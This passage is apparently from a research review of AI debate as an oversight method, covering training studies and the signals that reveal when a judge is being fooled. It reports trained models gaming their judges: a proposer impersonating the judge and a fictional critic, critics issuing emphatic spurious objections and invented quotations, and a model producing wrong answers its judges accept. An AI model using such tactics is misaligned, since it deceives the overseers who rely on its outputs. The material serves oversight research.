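| 2 | at least 6.3% | 47 |
| 3 | at least 1.6% | 191 |
| 5 | at least 0.1% | about 3,070 |

Under this protocol, an honest Alice with stable arguments never loses, so a single loss in the reruns is enough to reject the answer. A majority vote would accept a false answer that won 46 of 47 debates.

Real judges make mistakes, though. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 47 debates 38% of the time. The developer would then have to compare how often each answer loses instead of rejecting an answer after one loss. With five levels, this is very difficult, because a false answer might be exposed in only 0.1% of debates, a tenth of the judge's error rate.

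The new protocol improves on two weak points of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Bob can also follow the same procedure against any opponent, whereas a good estimator may have to be tailored to a particular prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

Li and colleagues haven't relaxed the stability condition, and they prove that nobody can within the usual theoretical model. In that model, Bob and the judge can learn whether a claim is true only by asking for human judgements, and they need roughly ρ^d of them. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 steps being right, and each of those depends on another 100. To reach the correct verdict 95% of the time, people would have to check at least 9,000 of the 10,000 small claims. More reruns or cleverer rules can't remove this requirement. Bob might be able to avoid it if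 he could recognise the flaw some other way, but Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could make use of that.

### Training small models as prover and estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They presented the paper at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and debated answers to reading-comprehension questions. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

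Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the researchers updated the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the larger models' verdicts. Every fifth round, they also updated the prover, rewarding it for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its errors varied widely from round to round without steadily improving. The prover hardly changed from its starting model, and its average reward was usually negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better.

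A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version was far from the theory. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, so it makes no sense to ask how stable the argument was. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

An estimator like that can look consistent. If a claim is true exactly when at least two of three independent subclaims are true, and Bob rates each subclaim 50% likely, the claim's probability is also 50%. Comparing Bob's estimates with one another then reveals no inconsistency, and only the judgement in the last round shows that Bob doesn't know the answers.

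Guan and Hou conclude that the right incentives don't guarantee that models will learn the right behaviour, and they think model size doesn't fully explain the failure. I find the first claim more convincing than the second. The protocol can't be tested with a model that is unable to break a claim into relevant parts, and training the 8-billion-parameter version for just 120 rounds took four days. The researchers also trained the estimator on verdicts from the larger models, not on the protocol's own scores. They kept the debates shallow and didn't plant any hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test whether prover-estimator debate would catch an obfuscated argument.

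### Is sensitivity a usable warning sign?

Sensitivity to small changes is a usable warning sign about an argument, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong. If a conclusion depends on every one of 100 steps, one undetected mistake could overturn it, which is also true of a correct proof. By contrast, when a debater wins with both answers, we know that one verdict is wrong.

A robust argument can also be wrong. Suppose all 66 papers rely on the same faulty instrument and no judge knows about the fault. Every paper passes inspection and ρ is a reassuring 3.9, but the conclusion is false. This error is stable, so it would persist however many times the debate was rerun.

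What a developer learns from ρ is how much a clean spot check is worth. Suppose a reviewer checks 11 different subclaims in an argument, would recognise a bad one, and finds none. If the conclusion were false, the chance that the reviewer would have found a mistake is:

| Argument | Chance of finding a mistake in 11 checks |
|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | at least 97% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | at least 22% |
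| All 100 steps must be right | at least 11% |

This could help with the 700 unanimous questions in the earlier audit, which reruns and side-swaps can't separate into right and wrong. For the robust arguments, a few checks by a competent reviewer would be good evidence. For the fragile ones, the developer would need a complete check, a formal proof or a different argument. Without one of these, the developer should treat the question as unanswered.

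Calculating ρ requires knowing how the conclusion depends on its subclaims. Li and colleagues assume a rule that everyone has agreed on in advance, such as a majority of papers. In an ordinary debate, Alice would also propose the rule, and she might present 66 papers as separate evidence when the conclusion depends on a single assumption they share. The calculated ρ would then be far too low, so a reviewer should check the rule before any of the papers.

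## Do the signals still work when debaters are trained to win?

Guan and Hou's prover and estimator hardly learned anything, so their experiment doesn't show what happens to a judge once debaters get good at winning. In several other experiments the models did learn, and some learned to exploit the judge.

Training rewards whatever persuades the judge. Suppose the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 10% of the time, and a few of the model's attempts use a phrase or layout that makes acceptance more likely. Those attempts earn more reward, so training makes them more common. The judge might then accept 50% of these wrong answers, and later 90%, turning an occasional error into a nearly stable one.

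The flip rate rises and then falls along this path, so it doesn't track the error rate. Two votes on the same answer differ 18% of the time when the chance of acceptance is 10% or 90%, and 50% of the time when it is 50%. A developer who compared reruns only before and after training would therefore see no change, though a check halfway through would show a higher flip rate.

Reruns are also less informative once a model wins most of the time. If 95% of all votes accept the model's answers, at most 5% of votes are dissenting, so the lower bound on the error rate can't exceed 5%, no matter how many of the accepted answers are wrong.

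All this is an inference from how the rewards work. To test it, we would need a record of split votes at each stage of training. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge voted eight times on every exchange, so they had the right data, but they published only averages. Their one remark about splits is that a critic who quibbled over the wording of a problem sometimes won a few of the votes but rarely a majority.

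### One model against a fixed judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run that they trained directly on the answer key.

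In the baseline, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge voted on it without hearing from a critic. The proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less and less often.

One published transcript shows what the proposer had learned. In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, over the course of a day. The secretary always types the top letter, and letter 8 was typed before lunch. The task is to count the possible orders in which the remaining letters are typed after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 was still to come and would be typed first, and answered 128. But letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive when the secretary is partway through the pile, and including those cases gives 704.

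After its solution, the proposer added comments written as if by the other participants, including "Bob can't find flaws", although this version of the game had no Bob. The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, the proposer was impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic in about 90% of its solutions.

A developer could notice that without an answer key. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, which a developer could track automatically. Someone reading a few transcripts a day would probably have stopped this run well before the end. It is less clear whether they would have stopped it near its best point, since accuracy peaked early and Kenton and colleagues don't say when the impersonation began.

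A developer watching the reward would have had no warning. The reward also rose on problems the model had not trained on, so testing the model on fresh questions with the same judge would have shown what looked like real improvement. The gap between familiar and fresh problems was smaller with the AI judge than in the run trained on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may vary little between questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If that's right, a trick learned on one set of questions will produce consistent errors on others too.

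### Adding a critic

In the debate version, one model played both proposer and critic. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The two-point gain over the baseline closes about 45% of the gap to the run with the answer key. The gain is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their calculation overstates its certainty because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the levelling off more important. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it helps if training for too long does little harm.

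The researchers got these results only after limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost all prompts. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues say that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in those runs. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, though the researchers worry that a short critique can't explain a subtle mistake.

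When one role wins nearly every debate, a developer can get a floor on the error rate from a rough idea of how good the answers are. If the judge accepts a share p of the answers and a share q of them are right, then:

error rate ≥ |p − q|

Suppose the critic wins 98% of the time, so the judge accepts 2% of the answers. If at least half of the answers are right, at least 48% of the verdicts are wrong. The developer needs evidence from outside the debates that at least half are right, such as the model's results on similar labelled problems before training. With that evidence, the win rate alone would have warned the developer about the runs without a word limit early enough to restart them.

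A more even contest is less informative. With the word limits in place, the critic still used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The win rate doesn't separate its sound objections from its unsound ones.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning beforehand. Against this judge, the critic often invented quotations from the proposer's solution. A simple program could have caught these by searching the solution for the quoted words. Letting the proposer reply also helped the judge, and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge.

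### Why a steady win rate is hard to read

Suppose the proposer wins 60% of its debates against the current critic at every stage of training. Several things could produce this steady win rate in self-play. Neither side may be learning anything, both could be getting better at mathematics at the same pace, both could be picking up tricks, or each could keep finding an answer to the other's latest strategy and then forgetting its old ones.

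To test whether the proposer and critic were still learning, Kenton and colleagues used cross-play between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They matched each proposer against critics saved 5% of the training run earlier and later. Against a fixed critic, later proposers won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Against a fixed proposer, later critics won more often for roughly the first 25%. After those points, the changes were no longer consistent, and the researchers saw no clear sign of strategies cycling.

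None of these measurements needs an answer key, but they show only who has become better at winning. When checked against the answer key, the proposer's accuracy levelled off at about the same point as its cross-play results, which suggests that the earlier progress was real. In the baseline, the proposer also kept doing better against a fixed judge, but much of the later progress came from manipulation.

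Cross-play would reveal more if the developer reused the same answers. Suppose 200 saved solutions each face an early critic and then a late one, and the judge accepts 130 after the early critic and 50 after the late one. The verdict has changed on at least 80 solutions, and one of the two verdicts on each of those must be wrong, so at least 80 of the 400 verdicts (20%) are wrong.

The late critic may have found real errors that the early one missed, or it may have persuaded the judge to reject good solutions. To check, the developer could have the late model defend the same 200 solutions against the early critic. Many two-sided wins, where the late model successfully attacks and defends the same solution, would suggest that its persuasiveness matters more than the quality of the solutions.

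### Worse verdicts, better answers

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment in which another team trained Qwen3-30B models to debate easier mathematics problems. In that experiment, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, but the proposer's answers still became more accurate.

With a small Llama model as judge, the verdicts got much worse after about 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the proposer, then attacked the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. A developer could detect this reversal without an answer key, because the critic contradicts itself within a single debate.

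Wrong verdicts therefore don't necessarily mean that training has failed. Training algorithms of this kind typically compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the ones that score above average. If correct solutions still win more often than wrong ones, training favors correct solutions even when the proposer loses most of its debates.

The made-up figures below show how the two can diverge. Half of the solutions are right, and a solution's chance of acceptance depends only on whether it is right.

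| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Advantage of being right | Error rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 30% | 40% |
| Critic attacks everything | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 37.5% | 26% |
| Critic always wins | 1% | 1% | none | 50% | 2% |

In the middle row the verdicts are worse than before, but a right solution still has a clear advantage, so the proposer can keep learning. In the bottom row that advantage is gone, and the proposer has nothing to learn from. This might be why accuracy rose in the Qwen experiment but collapsed when Kenton and colleagues let their critic write at any length. The flip rate falls with each row as the verdicts get worse.

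Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer during training does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In the three pairings where debate helped their judges, it lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left the share of right answers rejected roughly unchanged. They didn't train any models, so they haven't tested whether accepting wrong answers does more harm.

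In the Qwen experiment, a developer without an answer key would have seen the critic winning more often and could have read its tirades, which would have been reason enough to stop trusting the verdicts. But these signs would not have shown whether the proposer was still improving, and stopping the run would have meant losing a real gain. The main results come from a single training run for each setup, so another run might have gone differently.

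### Choosing the most persuasive answer

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, looked for a cheaper way to predict their results. For each question, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge and estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers could then work out what happens under best-of-N selection, where a proposer draws N solutions and submits the one the judge rates highest. A larger N puts more pressure on the judge. Even with this method, generating the debaters' text cost about $500 per question.

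Without a critic, more selection raised the proposer's win rate on ten programming problems but lowered its accuracy. On visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. A developer therefore couldn't have told from the win rate whether accuracy was rising or falling.

On the programming problems, adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. A developer can see the drop in win rate without an answer key. Before training on the winning answers, the developer could check which ones the judge rejects after seeing a critique.

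Critiques of the same program can also lead to very different verdicts. In one published example, a faulty program was supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after reading one critique and almost no chance after reading another. Arcadia Alignment presents the winning critique as a success because it found a case where the program's formula fails.

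The case is a real counterexample, but the critique's arithmetic is wrong. The walker starts midway between two endpoints, and its first step reaches one of them. Each later attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average, for a total of five. The program's formula gives six, while the critique gives four as the correct answer, so the same critique would also have rejected a correct program. The judge reached the right verdict, apparently without checking the arithmetic that persuaded it.

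Selecting the most damaging critiques made little difference to the proposer's accuracy overall. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the most damaging one. Reruns can therefore be used to improve the reward, by averaging their scores, as well as to test it.

Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that stayed fixed during training did no better than no critic, and they consider it essential to train both sides together. The two results may be compatible. Best-of-N selection can only pick from solutions the proposer already writes, one question at a time, while long training can produce tricks that work on every question and that a fixed critic has never encountered. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit, and its main tests used only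 28 questions.

### Does an outside judge notice?

If a model has learned one judge's weaknesses, its advantage should shrink with a different judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the first study to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on the story questions used in earlier debate research, with a specially trained GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. By the end of training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate.

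The finished debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of matches. In each match the two debated twice, swapping sides, and the winner was the one the judge had more confidence in on average. The floor from swapped win rates doesn't apply here, because a debater can win a match without winning both debates. If the judge is 90% confident in a debater on one side and 20% on the other, it wins the match with an average of 55%.

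Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants. After training, the consultants persuaded the judge more often (about 50% of the time, up from 36%), but the judge became no more accurate. The consultancy bound places no limit on accuracy at a 50% win rate, so it would not have helped.

Showing the speeches to a second judge did help. When an ordinary GPT-4o judged the same debates and consultancies, its win rates across the saved versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98 with the first judge's. For the consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on one judge. The trained debater also quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories as before, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. A developer could have measured all of this during training without an answer key, and would have been right to take it as a sign that debate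 was working better than consultancy. However, agreement between judges is reassuring only if they don't have the same weaknesses.

Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that the signals often still work when debaters are trained to win. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school mathematics questions and then judged its own answers, and training made it favour the kind it had accepted. Nobody argued against the answers, so this was closer to consultancy than to debate. Zhou made the model answer in a short format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy at about 20% while the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94% over training.

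At least 74% of the final verdicts were therefore wrong. Rerunning the judge could not have shown that more than 6% were wrong, because only 6% of the verdicts were rejections.

Two judges from other companies read the same answers. Zhou reports how often each one accepted right and wrong answers, so we can work out what a developer without the answer key would have seen. The figures are for one of the three training runs.

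| Judge | Answers accepted before training | Answers accepted after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 72% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 93% | 92% |

A developer who compared Qwen with Llama would have seen the gap grow from 18 to 33 percentage points, which raises the lowest possible average error rate for the two judges from 9% to about 17%. Their true average was about 63% by then, but the growing gap was a reasonable warning that something had gone wrong. If the developer had compared Qwen with Gemma instead, the gap would have shrunk from 9 points to 1, and the training would have looked successful.

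After training, all three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers (55%), compared with about 497 (47%) if their mistakes had been independent. The gap was much larger before training, when they unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% expected under independence. The judges shared many weaknesses from the start, and training seems mainly to have produced more answers that exploited them rather than to have made the judges' mistakes more alike.

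Rewarding the model for satisfying all three judges didn't solve the problem. When Zhou did this, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen model that had no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%. Adding a judge to the reward creates an incentive to exploit that judge's weaknesses, so a developer who wants an independent check has to keep at least one judge out of the reward.

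The outcome also varied by chance. In a repeat with Gemma 3 12B as both the model and its own judge, three of five training runs went wrong in the same way, though the five differed only in their random starting conditions. In those three, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 percentage points and many answers became so long that they were cut off. A developer could compare several runs and inspect any whose acceptance rate diverges from the others. Length is not a dependable sign, though, because the wrong answers that fooled the Qwen judge became shorter.

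Zhou had much more success by changing what the judge did before its verdict. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and check the proposed answer made little difference, and the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers in a sample of the questions. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. Having the judge solve the problem without seeing the proposed answer worked equally well.

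By this method, the judge would have accepted about 20% of all the answers, but it accepted over 90% in its ordinary verdicts. A developer would easily notice a contradiction that large. It would have appeared before training began, when the judge already accepted 72% in its ordinary verdicts.

The method works only if the judge can solve the problems. This judge got 93% of them right when it was allowed to reason. On programming tasks, a smaller judge that usually failed to find its own solution did slightly worse when it had to commit to one first. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out research plans and summaries. It would give little protection on the questions debate is meant for, which the judge can't answer alone.
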